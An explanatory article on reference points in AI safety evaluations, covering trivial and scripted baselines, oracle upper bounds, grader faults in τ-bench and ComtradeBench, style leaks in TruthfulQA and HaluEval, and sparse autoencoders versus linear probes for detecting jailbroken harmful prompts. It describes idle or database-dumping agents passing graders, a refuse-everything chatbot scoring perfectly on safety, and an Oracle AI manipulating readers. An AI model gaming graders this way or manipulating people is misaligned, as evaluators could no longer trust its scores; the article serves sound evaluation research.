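# Baselines, oracle upper bounds and negative results in AI safety evaluations

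## What a safety score is compared with

A safety evaluation tests how an AI system behaves where its behaviour could do harm, or how well a safeguard catches such behaviour. The evaluator gives the system a set of cases, a grader marks the results, and a metric turns the marks into a number. A simple evaluation can send a chatbot a list of harmful requests and count how many it refuses. A more elaborate one can have an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) run a simulated airline desk, and count how many bookings end up as company policy requires.

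*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, distinguishes a task (one case with its success criteria) from a trial (one attempt at the task). A model may pass a task in one trial and fail it in the next. The grader may be code, a second language model with written criteria, or a person. Code is fast and repeatable but rejects good answers that take an unexpected form. A model can grade free text, but its marks vary between runs and need checking against human judgement, which is slow and expensive. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in a simulated airline's policy and got the customer a better result, but the grader failed it.

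Whether a higher score is safer also depends on the metric. Higher is safer if the metric is the share of harmful requests that a chatbot refuses, but not if it is the share of attacks that get through or the score on a test of knowledge useful for making a chemical weapon. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for presenting evaluation results that summarises the metric for lay readers in one sentence, such as "Higher scores rank higher". A safety report also needs to state which end of the scale is safer.

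A safety score means little on its own. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the government network formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, recommends baselines because without them nobody can tell whether 10% on a test is a strong or a poor performance. The guidance is mostly about capability tests, but safety tests have the same problem. Published results often lack this context. Reuel and colleagues checked 635 benchmarks against a list of 28 documentation items. The score and its type were always present, but the items needed to compare the score with others were systematically missing. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the items on the list. Some of the missing items may exist but not have been collected, since only 211 of the benchmarks had a matching description in the database that supplied much of the documentation.

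### An invented detector

Suppose a team builds a detector that labels a chatbot's answers as honest or deceptive. The team tests it on 200 answers, half of them deceptive, and measures its accuracy, the share of answers it labels correctly. The new detector scores 78%, and the team's old one scores 70%. The team trained the new detector on the old one's labels because nobody would supply the correct labels in real use.

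The team then publishes a headline scorecard, the short table or figure where most readers get an evaluation's result. Its only line is "70% to 78%".

The invented example assumes that somebody knows which of the 200 answers are deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers currently lack examples they can label that confidently, at least for strategic deception, where a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to get some outcome. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice does mislead her, but it may be producing a trained response without aiming to make her believe anything. A model in a fictional scenario that encourages lying may only be following instructions to play a part. A prompt can also sometimes change what a model treats as true, so that an apparent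 lie is better described as an honest mistake. In a real study, labelling errors like these could shift every score in the comparison.

### The reference points

A reference point is any score that a reader can compare with a reported result. The team's scorecard has one, the 70%. This is a starting score, which is the score of the untreated model or the previous method before the change being tested.

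A trivial baseline is the score of a system with no relevant ability, such as one that guesses, does nothing, refuses everything or never sees the question. A program that calls every answer "honest" scores 50% on a test set in which half the answers are honest. Such scores can be high in published tests. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) found that an agent that quits at once passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents.

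A rule-based baseline is the score of a classifier or filter that follows a few written rules. The team's keyword rule, which flags any answer containing a phrase from a short list, scores 68%. For agents, the counterpart is a scripted baseline, the score of an agent that carries out a fixed, hand-written sequence of actions.

Two limits lie above the new detector's 78%. An oracle upper bound is the measured score of a system that has information the tested method may not use. Here that information is the true labels: the team trains one more detector on correct labels, for training answers separate from the 200, and it scores 82%. The perfect-score ceiling is the highest value the metric allows, whether or not any system can reach it, so for accuracy it is 100%. (Where lower is safer, as with successful attacks, the perfect score sits at the bottom of the scale.)

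A gain can be expressed as a fraction of the distance to either limit. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the fraction of the gap a method closes between a weak teacher's score and an oracle upper bound. Headroom closed is the fraction it closes between the starting score and a perfect score. In the example, the old detector is both the weak teacher and the starting point, so the two measures differ only in which limit they use.

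A human baseline is the score that people of a stated skill level get on the same tasks under stated conditions. These details matter because the humans in "better than the average human" could be virologists or passers-by. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to describe who the people were, how they were recruited and how the developer drew out their performance. It asks developers without a human baseline to explain why one was unsuitable or impractical and to offer another comparison point. The invented team has no human baseline.

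| System | Accuracy on the 200 answers | Role of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "honest" | 50% | Trivial baseline |
| Keyword rule | 68% | Rule-based baseline |
| Old detector | 70% | Starting score |
| New detector | 78% | Reported result |
| Detector trained on the true labels | 82% | Oracle upper bound |

Negative and null results also belong beside a safety score. A negative result is a finding that a method does not help, does harm, or does not carry over to a new setting. For example, the new detector might turn out worse than the old one on answers in Spanish. A null result is weaker because it fails to detect a difference without showing that there is none. How much reassurance it can give depends on how many trials the evaluator could run, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats that limit as computable.

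A positive control is a case known to contain the effect, included to show that the test can detect it. Before concluding that a chatbot never deceives anyone, an evaluator should add some deceptive answers to the test and check whether the detector flags them. A failure suite is a fixed set of cases chosen because systems fail on them. The evaluator reports the selection rule and the counts along with it.

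### Three meanings of "oracle"

The word "oracle" turns up in this literature with three unrelated meanings, and a reader who searches for it will meet all of them.

In the name of an upper bound, "oracle" means that the system has information the ordinary version lacks. *CELEUS* (2026), for example, presents a method for evaluating a language model from a selected sample of labelled cases. Its oracle version uses all the labels to choose the sample, while the ordinary version has to estimate them. The paper also distinguishes its oracle from the mathematically optimal way of choosing cases. An oracle upper bound is a measurement of one particular system, so a better-built system might beat it.

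Some papers call an oracle upper bound a "ceiling". For *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. They separately trained the larger model on correct labels and called its score the "strong ceiling performance". *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same design and term. This ceiling may be well below a perfect score of 100%.

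In software testing, an oracle is the grader, the mechanism that decides whether a run passed. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses the term this way for agent benchmarks and points out that a benchmark's oracle always returns a verdict, whether or not the verdict is valid. It cites a study by Rabinovich and colleagues of airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Between 8% and 17% of the actions that changed the database broke policy without showing up in the outcome, even where the final database matched the answer key.

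A grader can also cause scoring errors by altering the data being scored. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, audited τ-bench, whose grader replays the correct solution in the agent's database to work out what the end state should be, then leaves the database in that state. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own program, which never reads the database again. But Chen's scoring program read the database after each session had ended, when it already contained the correct solution, so an agent that had changed nothing could pass the database check. After Chen replayed all 4,320 recorded sessions against a clean database, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

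The drop ranged from 24 to 34 percentage points across agents and moved the apparent leader, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, into third place. Its original lead was too small to count as a real difference, and so is the new leader's. Baselines and upper bounds normally go through the same grader as the result, and Chen's audit is good evidence that a fault in the grader doesn't necessarily cancel out when scores are compared.

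The remaining meaning is unrelated to measurement. In writing about the risks of very capable AI, an Oracle is a system that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worry that most such systems would have a motive to manipulate people through their answers. They propose two remedies, one that makes the Oracle choose each answer as if nobody would read it and another that strictly limits how much information an answer can carry. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) still uses the term this way when it discusses whether anyone could build such a system and keep it isolated.

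### Reading "70% to 78%" alone

The team's printed line shows little more than that the new detector did better than the old one. It doesn't include the score that a detector with no skill would get, which depends on the mix of cases. A program that always says "honest" would look far more impressive on a set made up mostly of honest answers. The reader also can't tell whether the old detector was worth beating, or whether a list of keywords, which takes almost no computing to run, would have done about as well.

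The top of the scale has the same problem. With no other limit given, most people will compare 78% with 100% and conclude that the detector has a lot of room to improve. They can't tell from the score whether any detector of this kind could do much better.

Accuracy lumps together deceptive answers that the detector missed and honest answers that it flagged, and anyone deciding whether to deploy the detector will care a great deal which error is more common. The line also doesn't show whether the gain would hold on a new set of 200 answers or for a different chatbot, how many other versions the team tried and dropped, or whether both detectors were tested on the same cases. The last doubt is reasonable, because McCaslin and colleagues note reports that, in the wider field of capability testing, companies have compared their models with competitors' outdated scores.

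The evaluator can supply most of what is missing, starting with the trivial baseline. This takes little effort, and if the baseline is unexpectedly high, the cases or the grader may need repair before anyone uses them to measure anything else. The simple alternative comes next, a written rule for a detector or a script for an agent, because a complicated method that cannot beat it may not be worth pursuing. The oracle upper bound takes more effort, since somebody has to obtain the withheld information and build a system that uses it, but without it the evaluator cannot report what share of the gap between the baseline and the upper bound a method closes.

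After working out that share, the evaluator examines negative and null results, the settings where the method made things worse or made no visible difference. These settings are also a good place to look for cases for the failure suite. The evaluator builds the headline table last because its rows come from all this earlier work.

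## Measuring what a system scores by guessing or doing nothing

The invented detector's trivial baseline of 50% came from arithmetic alone. For many published tests, arithmetic gives the wrong figure because the score also depends on how the grader handles odd outputs, such as an empty reply. The score of an agent that quits immediately in τ-bench depends on this too. The evaluator therefore has to build the systems that guess or do nothing and run them.

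### Choosing the useless systems

The evaluator first lists strategies that need no ability but might still earn credit under the metric. The evaluator then scores each one with the same grader used for the real system and reports the highest score as the trivial baseline.

| Strategy | What it means for the invented detector | Where it can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | Flip a coin for each answer | Tests with few options per question |
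| Give one constant answer | Call every answer "honest" | Tests where most cases have the same label |
| Return nothing | Output no label at all | Graders that accept silence as a correct outcome |
| Refuse or flag everything | Call every answer "deceptive" | Metrics that count only harm |
| Answer with the question hidden | Look only at the answer's length and style | Tests whose right answers look different from the wrong ones |

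The evaluator should average the score from random guessing over many runs or calculate the expected score. On 200 answers, one round of coin-flipping scores between about 43% and 57% in 95% of cases, so a single run could put the baseline several points off. The evaluator should also score giving the same answer every time, trying each label in turn. If 180 of the 200 answers were honest, always saying "honest" would score 90%, well above the new detector's 78%.

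Hiding the question takes more work because the evaluator usually has to train a small classifier on whatever remains visible. The classifier has to be tested on unseen cases, with both answers to any one question kept together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the classifier may do well by matching wording from its training cases.

The highest score from a trivial strategy is the right one to report because it shows how far a system can get without the ability being tested. A keyword list that somebody might deploy is a separate comparison, since it has at least some relevant ability. The hypothetical team finds no trivial strategy that beats 50%, so its trivial baseline stays at 50%.

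*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* includes a checklist item recommending that developers report the result of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, and KernelBench, which tests whether they can write code for graphics chips, both failed this item. Reporting a score of zero is also useful, because it shows readers that the benchmark gives no credit for doing nothing. The paper's example report for BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, lists a score of 0% for the do-nothing agent.

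### Why an idle agent passes τ-bench

In τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer under a written company policy. The grader compares the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced, and on some tasks it also checks that the agent's replies contain required text.

Some customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, sees that the fare rules don't allow a refund and refuses, leaving the database unchanged. If the task has no required text, the grader can't distinguish this agent from one that did nothing, so it passes both. Such tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set, which is why the idle agent scores 38% and 6.0%.

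*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* also describes a "spamming" agent, which prints the entire database and scores 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on retail tasks. The extra passes come from tasks with a required text, because the grader only checks that the text appears somewhere in the output. Adding a required text to every refusal task would therefore not be enough if the text were as short as "4", which an agent can produce by accident. A better fix would be for the grader to check that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer no.

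The reported baseline for the airline set should be 40%, because the spamming agent scored higher than the idle one. τ-bench also has a stricter measure, used for reliability, that requires success in all of several attempts. Both agents behave identically every time, so their scores stay the same on this measure. Real agents are less consistent and tend to lose points on it, which brings them closer to the baseline.

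An agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had scored 35% on the airline tasks, below both useless agents. It may still have had some ability, making changes that an idle agent never could but losing points by altering bookings it should have left alone. Subtracting the baseline from an agent's score doesn't show how well it does on tasks that require action. Out of every 100 airline tasks, an agent can pass 38 by doing nothing and must act to pass the other 62. An agent that passes 60 might have passed all 38 of the first group and 22 of the second, or none of the first and 60 of the second. Its success rate on the tasks that require action could be anything from 35% to 97%. The evaluator can remove this uncertainty by reporting the two groups separately.

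The official τ-bench grader does catch bad actions. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded conversations through it. Conversations that had passed before scored 1.0 again, but the score fell to zero when they corrupted one change to the database or made a required answer wrong. An evaluator who ran only this kind of check might reasonably have trusted the grader. The check misses the idle agent because that agent takes no action that could be wrong.

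Zhang and colleagues found a worse case in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, where an agent has to fetch pages of trade records from an unreliable data service, clean them and submit them. The original grader checked the format of the submission and the agent's own log of its work, but did not compare the records with the true ones. An empty data file scored 0.648 out of 1 when the format and log were in order. A file of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct file.

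A high floor like this can make failure look like middling performance. In a separate run, models had to do all the fetching and cleaning themselves. The submissions from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, were entirely wrong and scored zero when compared with the true records, but the original grader gave them 0.523. Readers who saw only that score would probably conclude that the model did about half of the job, although it was lower than the 0.648 for an empty file.

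WebArena, which tests agents on websites, has a smaller version of the τ-bench fault. Some of its tasks have "N/A" as the correct answer, and the language model that grades them accepts an empty reply. Grader faults can also lower scores, but that affects the highest attainable score, not the floor.

### Answering TruthfulQA with the question hidden

TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark, asks questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. It originally had 817 questions with free-text answers, but many later users chose a multiple-choice version, in which each question has one true option and several false ones.

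In January 2025 two researchers showed that the answer options themselves revealed much about which one was correct. One question is whether water can be turned into wine. One option says no, and the others say yes, either plainly or with a reason, such as that miracles allow it or that Jesus did it. If the option about Jesus were true, the plain "yes" would be true as well. Only one option can be correct, so a test-taker can rule out the option about Jesus. Another trick is to pick the option least like the rest, since the false ones are often paraphrases of each other.

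The researchers worked through 256 of the questions. Random guessing would score 22.4%, and always picking the odd one out would score 73%. A simple decision tree that applied both tricks and then guessed among the remaining options would reach 79.6%, close to the best published score at the time, 80.8%. The 79.6% is theoretical, and the researchers later said it was possibly a little high. When they had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the two tricks with the question hidden, it scored 66.6%, still higher than the 60% GPT-4 had scored at its release. For a headline scorecard, 66.6% is the better baseline because it was measured.

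In response, TruthfulQA was updated with a binary-choice version that gives each question one true answer and one false one, so neither is the odd one out. The two answers were also meant to match in length and format where possible.

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) checked whether that had worked. They reduced each answer in all 790 pairs of the new version to six numbers: how many negations it contains, whether it opens with one, how much it hedges, how many words it has, the average length of those words, and how varied they are. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to label single answers as true or false from these numbers alone, without access to the questions or the meaning of the answers.

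The classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the signal came from negation. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, but only 6% of the false ones do, which makes sense in a test about misconceptions, where the truth is often "No, that doesn't happen". Without the negation count, accuracy fell to 62.5%.

Namjoo and colleagues note that 68.9% is higher than the top score on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard in May 2026 (66.9%), but that the two numbers measure different things. The models on the leaderboard answer questions, while the classifier labels one answer at a time without seeing a question. To get a baseline for a model that chooses between two answers, an evaluator should have the classifier pick the answer in each pair that it rates as more likely to be true.

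A stronger classifier scores higher, but its score is harder to interpret. Chandak and colleagues, in a 2025 study that Namjoo and colleagues cite, trained the small language model Qwen3-4B on the answer options alone and reached 83% on the binary version of TruthfulQA. Some of that 83% probably comes from knowledge that TruthfulQA is meant to test, because a language model can classify "Water cannot be turned into wine" as true without the question. The six-number classifier has no such knowledge, so its lower score is clearer evidence of a leak.

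### Leaks in other benchmarks

Namjoo and colleagues ran the same six features on 13 other benchmarks, where they relied on AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Unlike accuracy, it can't be raised by giving the same answer every time on a lopsided test. Accuracy was high on two of the benchmarks, SelfCheckGPT and OpenBookQA, because most of their answers share a label.

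TruthfulQA's AUC was 0.715. The AUC was 0.973 on the question-answering part of HaluEval, a widely used test of whether a model can spot made-up answers. The made-up answers there average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so length alone is nearly enough to tell them apart. Before the January 2025 analysis, the same researchers had found that a cutoff of 27 characters sorts 93.3% of these answers correctly, while GPT-3.5, which read them, managed 62.6%. A score of 90% on this test therefore shows very little about hallucination, since the length cutoff scores higher.

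Leaks also spread when benchmarks borrow from each other. HaluBench copied 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples word for word from HaluEval, and the AUC on those examples is 0.971. MedHallu, a medical counterpart, had an AUC of 0.821, which length only partly explains. BoolQ and PIQA, which test reading and everyday reasoning, had AUCs of 0.525 and 0.509, so a real benchmark can come close to chance.

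A low figure gives only limited reassurance, though, because it covers only the features that somebody thought to try. The six here came from looking at TruthfulQA in English. Other features might reveal a leak that these miss, and some shortcuts only work when the question is visible.

### Whether models use the shortcut

A question-blind score shows that the test leaks, but not that any particular model benefits from the leak. A model could use subject knowledge to answer, rather than stylistic cues such as the longest option usually being right.

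TruthfulQA's creators argued that models had mostly not been using the tricks in the old multiple-choice version, because nearly all the models they tried scored higher on the binary version, where those tricks don't work. This is decent evidence against heavy use, since a model that relied on the tricks should have scored lower without them, but weak evidence against moderate use. Guessing scores 50% with two options and about 22% in the old version, so scores would go up anyway, and that increase could outweigh a modest loss from no longer being able to use the tricks.

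Another way to look for an effect is to clean the benchmark and see what changes. Namjoo and colleagues wrote a program that finds the pair of answers that most reinforces the overall difference in style, removes it, retrains the classifier and repeats until the AUC is at most 0.53. It then puts back any pair whose return doesn't push the AUC above that limit. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, with an AUC of 0.528 and an accuracy of 52.2%. (The low AUC is partly built in, because the program pruned against the same six features that produced it.)

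They then ranked 14 open models on the full set and on the cleaned one. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.915, where 1 means the same order. Deleting pairs at random also changes a ranking, and rankings on random sets of 476 pairs had an average correlation of 0.961 with the full-set ranking. About 8% of the random sets had a lower correlation than the cleaned set. Cleaning therefore changed the order slightly more than a typical random cut, but not by enough to be sure that the leak contributed.

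This is reassuring for anyone who used TruthfulQA to decide which of two models was better, but it is weaker evidence about whether the scores were inflated. If the leak had raised every model's score by ten points, cleaning the data would lower the scores without changing the ranking. The 14 models ranged from distilgpt2, a tiny model from 2019, to the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Rankings tend to be stable when models differ that much in ability, so the result may not hold for a handful of closely matched frontier models.

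The clearest evidence that classifiers use the shortcut comes from training them. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers built on nine existing language and text-embedding models to recognise true answers from TruthfulQA. They tested these on 131 new pairs with the style reversed, so that the false answer was the longer, hedged one that opened with a negation. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer only 26.7% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It scored 45.0% when trained on the cleaned set instead. With that change, five of the nine classifiers improved by a statistically significant amount on the reversed pairs, and none changed significantly on 131 ordinary pairs written without regard to style.

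So training on TruthfulQA can teach a classifier to judge style. This matters for safety work because researchers train lie detectors on such data, but it doesn't prove that a chatbot relies on style when it answers the questions without training on them. To test for this, an evaluator can sort the pairs by whether style favours the true answer or the false one, and compare the chatbot's accuracy on the two groups. A large gap would suggest that the chatbot relies on style, although the groups could also differ in difficulty. Reversed pairs like the 131 above give a cleaner test.

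### Scores that reward refusing or staying still

Many safety metrics count only harm, and a system that does nothing causes none. Suppose a team tests a deception detector on 100 deceptive answers and 100 honest ones, but reports only the share of deceptive answers it catches. A program that flags every answer would score 100%, even though it would wrongly flag all the honest ones. A chatbot that refuses every request would also score 100% on a test made up only of harmful requests.

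If a chatbot can get a perfect safety score by refusing every request, no system can beat that baseline, and changing the test cases doesn't help. The evaluator needs a second score for usefulness, such as the share of harmless requests that the chatbot answers properly, on which a chatbot that refuses everything gets 0%. Both scores have to come from the same version of the system with the same settings. Otherwise, a developer could take the safety score from a cautious version and the usefulness score from a helpful one. Some of the harmless requests should also resemble harmful ones, since a crude filter would wrongly refuse those.

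A robot that never moved would be counted as safe on nearly every attempt in *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested 24 robot control models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, on simulated tabletop and kitchen tasks. It counted an attempt as safe if the robot stayed within every limit that applied to the task, such as keeping contact forces under 200 newtons and not pushing a bystander object more than 5 millimetres.

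They therefore checked whether any model's safety score came from inaction. For each of 81 combinations of model and task set, they counted how many of the attempts that were safe but failed the task were ones in which the robot never touched anything. In 70 combinations there were none, and the highest share in any was 7.2%. Leaving out every attempt without contact changed the safety score by at most 3.8 percentage points.

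The check catches complete inaction, but it wouldn't catch a robot that brushes the table once and then stops, because any contact counts as activity. Such minimal activity is unlikely to explain most of the scores, though. In these tests, failed attempts broke a limit 58% of the time and successful ones 22%, so failing was generally not a way of staying safe.

Fan and colleagues report the success rate next to the safety rate, along with the share of all attempts that succeeded but broke a limit. That last number can mislead on its own, since a robot that never succeeds gets the best possible score, zero. In the kitchen tasks, about 46% of successes were unsafe for both GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 and Xiaomi-Robotics-1. As a share of all attempts, however, unsafe successes were 20.0% for GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 and 37.7% for Xiaomi-Robotics-1. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 looks almost twice as dangerous by this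 measure because it succeeded in 81.9% of its attempts, compared with 43.1% for GigaWorld-Policy-0.1.

Subtracting unsafe successes from all successes gives the share of attempts that were both successful and safe, which is 23.1% for GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 and 44.2% for Xiaomi-Robotics-1. A robot that stays still scores zero on this measure. The safety rate still needs to be reported alongside it, because a harmless failure and a failure that smashes a shelf both count as zero.

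## Testing a simple rule-based or scripted alternative

A simple alternative is something a person might use instead of the new method, such as the invented team's keyword rule, which scored 68%. Comparing the method with this alternative tests the method itself, whereas a trivial baseline tests the benchmark. The old detector beat the rule by two points, or four answers out of 200, so users had little reason to run it. The new detector beats the rule by ten points, and anyone deciding whether to pay for the detector needs to know that.

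### Choosing the alternative

A good simple alternative is whatever a competent person would try first if the new method didn't exist. For a filter on text or on an agent's commands, that is usually a list of forbidden phrases or patterns. For an agent, it can be a fixed script, perhaps with a rule for retrying failed tool calls. If the new method is a specially trained model, an ordinary model with a well-written prompt may do the same job. If the new method is an elaborate way of improving a model, a standard automatic search over the model's existing settings may achieve much of the gain.

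For methods that examine a model's internals, the usual alternative is a linear probe. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and compares the total with a cutoff. It takes little compute to train and run.

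Testing two alternatives is often enough: the lowest-effort one that somebody would plausibly deploy and the strongest simple one known. If a method is shown to beat only the first, a little more effort on a simple alternative might have closed the gap.

### Giving the alternative a fair chance

A badly built scripted alternative can make a weak method look good. The evaluator should therefore give the alternative the same training data, information about each test case and amount of tuning as the method being tested, and then report the results of its best version.

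Suppose the invented team wrote its first keyword list in an hour, and that list scored 61%. Because the team had tried twelve versions of the new detector, it also tried twelve keyword lists, and the best was the one that scored 68%. If the team had stopped at the first list, it would have reported that the detector led by 17 points instead of 10.

The team has to choose the best list on a separate validation set and score only that list on the 200 test answers. Choosing by test score would inflate the reported accuracy, because the winning list's score would partly reflect luck. If twelve lists were all truly 68% accurate and made unrelated mistakes, the highest test score would be about 73% on average. The same rule applies to the twelve versions of the detector.

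"The same amount of tuning" could mean the same number of versions, the same computing time or the same number of working hours. Twelve keyword lists take far less computing time than twelve detectors, so no single definition is fair in every case. The evaluator should say which definition the comparison used.

### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

Research on sparse autoencoders shows how much a strong simple alternative can change a conclusion. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on another model's activations. It converts each list of activations into a much longer list in which almost every number is zero, and is trained to rebuild the original list from the longer one. Researchers hope that each entry in the longer list, called a latent, corresponds to a concept a person could name, such as a question mark or a mention of living rooms. The training needs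 no labels, so researchers don't have to choose the concepts in advance.

Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's latents directly. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an informal account of a different check. They reasoned that if SAEs will one day help with ambitious safety problems, they should already make some practical task easier. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised with jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model to ignore its safety training.

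They expected SAEs to be most useful on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A linear probe uses every activation, so it can learn spurious patterns in its training data, such as the absence of questions from the harmful examples. A probe that uses only a few latents should be less prone to this, if those latents match relevant concepts like danger or violence.

For training, the team combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another and added four jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. It also made harmless prompts that contain harmful text, such as one asking how many words a dangerous request has. The shifted test set came from other datasets and used two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks involving harmful text, such as asking for synonyms. The training set had 4,046 examples and the shifted test set had 3,850. All the probes read activations from Gemma 2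 9B, an open Google model.

The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on both the training data and new examples of the same kind, and 0.999 on the shifted set. Probes that used a single latent couldn't fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents did nearly perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on the shifted set, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

Smith and colleagues then checked whether the SAEs were at a disadvantage because they had been trained on general text rather than chatbot conversations. The team trained new SAEs on chat data and adapted the old ones to it, but this closed only about half of the gap. The remaining gap came partly from information that the SAEs lost. When the team trained a linear probe on the activations the SAEs reconstructed, its AUC fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on shifted ones (0.039 with an adapted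 SAE).

One weakness of the comparison is that the linear probe scored 0.999, so neither SAEs nor any other method could have beaten it by a visible margin. The test is still strong evidence that this task did not require an SAE.

SAEs also helped the team find a flaw in the data, a benefit the scores don't measure. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team cleaned up differences like this before the final comparison, which probably improved the linear probe's score on the shifted set too.

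### Early gains that disappeared

One task could simply be a bad match for SAEs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader test on 113 datasets, with tasks that ranged from spotting ungrammatical sentences to guessing whether a headline had run on the front page. They expected ordinary probes to win when training data was plentiful and clean, so they also created four difficult conditions:

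- very few training examples, down to two
- lopsided training and test sets, with as little as 5% of the examples in one class
- wrong labels on up to half of the training examples
- test examples that differed from the training ones, for instance because they were in another language

Their main comparison copied the choice a practitioner would face. For each dataset, they trained five kinds of ordinary probe with ten settings each, picked the best on validation data and recorded its test score. They then added SAE probes to the pool and repeated the selection. Any rise in the test score would be the benefit of having SAEs available. This design also stops researchers from trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happens to do best on the test set.

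With plentiful, clean data, the selection procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. With few examples or lopsided classes, it chose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but the average didn't improve. Validation data would have been misleading in the other two conditions, wrong labels and changed test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe. The SAE probe gave no meaningful advantage with wrong labels and often did worse with changed test data. In one task, a latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French.

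An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. That study used every token in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token, and their SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. When they switched the SAE probes to every token, on a random 60 of the datasets, the win rate rose to 19.6%.

The ordinary probes in this comparison read only the last token, so they had less information than the SAE probes. The researchers then built an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to give more weight, and let both methods choose between the last token and all of them. The SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%, so more than half of the earlier wins had come from the difference in information.

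The same thing happened when the researchers used SAEs to find faults in datasets. One latent picked out ungrammatical sentences that were labelled as grammatical in CoLA, a well-known grammar dataset. Another showed that the AI-written texts in a different dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The researchers later found the same faults by examining their logistic regression probes more closely, although at first it had seemed that only an SAE could reveal them.

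The single latent was still considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled CoLA sentences. Public tools also provide ready-made descriptions of many latents, so finding such faults may be quicker with an SAE even when other methods would work.

### How far the SAE results reach

Smith and colleagues made fundamental SAE research a lower priority but did not call the tools useless. They couldn't tell whether their SAEs had learned the relevant concepts badly, which might be fixable, or whether harmful intent is not a combination of a few concepts inside the model. They also pointed to encouraging results from other uses of SAEs, such as auditing models and suggesting hypotheses about labelled text.

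Kantamneni and colleagues consider probing only a proxy for usefulness, and even a perfect set of concepts might improve a probe only slightly. They also didn't tune the two kinds of probe perfectly equally. They used layer 20 of the model because the ordinary probes did best there, and SAE probes might have done better at another layer. But they narrowed down the SAEs using average test scores, which could have favoured SAEs a little. Either choice could matter in a close comparison, but an average over 113 datasets is less sensitive to them.

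Gallifant and colleagues, also in 2025, got the opposite result. Their SAE probes beat ordinary probes on safety-related datasets after several changes, including using every token, all the latents, and an on-or-off value for each latent. The ordinary probes read only a single token, so the SAE probes may have done better partly because they had more information. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried on-or-off values and found no significant benefit. They compared eight SAE designs released between 2023 and 2024 as well, and the newer ones were not significantly better for probing.

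These win rates all come from tasks with labelled examples, where a linear probe is an alternative. They provide little evidence about cases where a researcher doesn't yet know what to look for and so has no labels to train a probe on.

### Simple alternatives to agents

For agents, the simple alternative is a program with hand-written decision rules. In *ToolMisuseBench*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) tested three such programs on 1,000 simulated tasks involving databases, document retrieval, files and scheduling. The benchmark deliberately causes faults, such as tools timing out, tools changing the format they expect or services denying access. The first program followed basic rules. The second could also repair common errors in its tool calls, and the third added a layer meant to keep it within policy. All three had the same limits on steps, calls and retries.

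The repair rules raised recovery, the benchmark's measure of how often an agent gets past a fault, from zero to 25.0%. But 25.0% of the tasks were completed with or without the rules, and the rules slightly increased the average number of calls per task, from 2.95 to 3.25. Reporting only recovery would have made the rules look like a major improvement.

The policy layer changed none of the overall scores. Sigdel and Baral conclude that it was too narrow to matter on these tasks and warn against treating it as a full system for reasoning about policy. They did not test any agent built on a language model, so the results can't show whether one is needed. Their scores are a baseline for such an agent, at least on the faults that the programs could handle. All three programs scored zero on tasks with denied access or rate limits.

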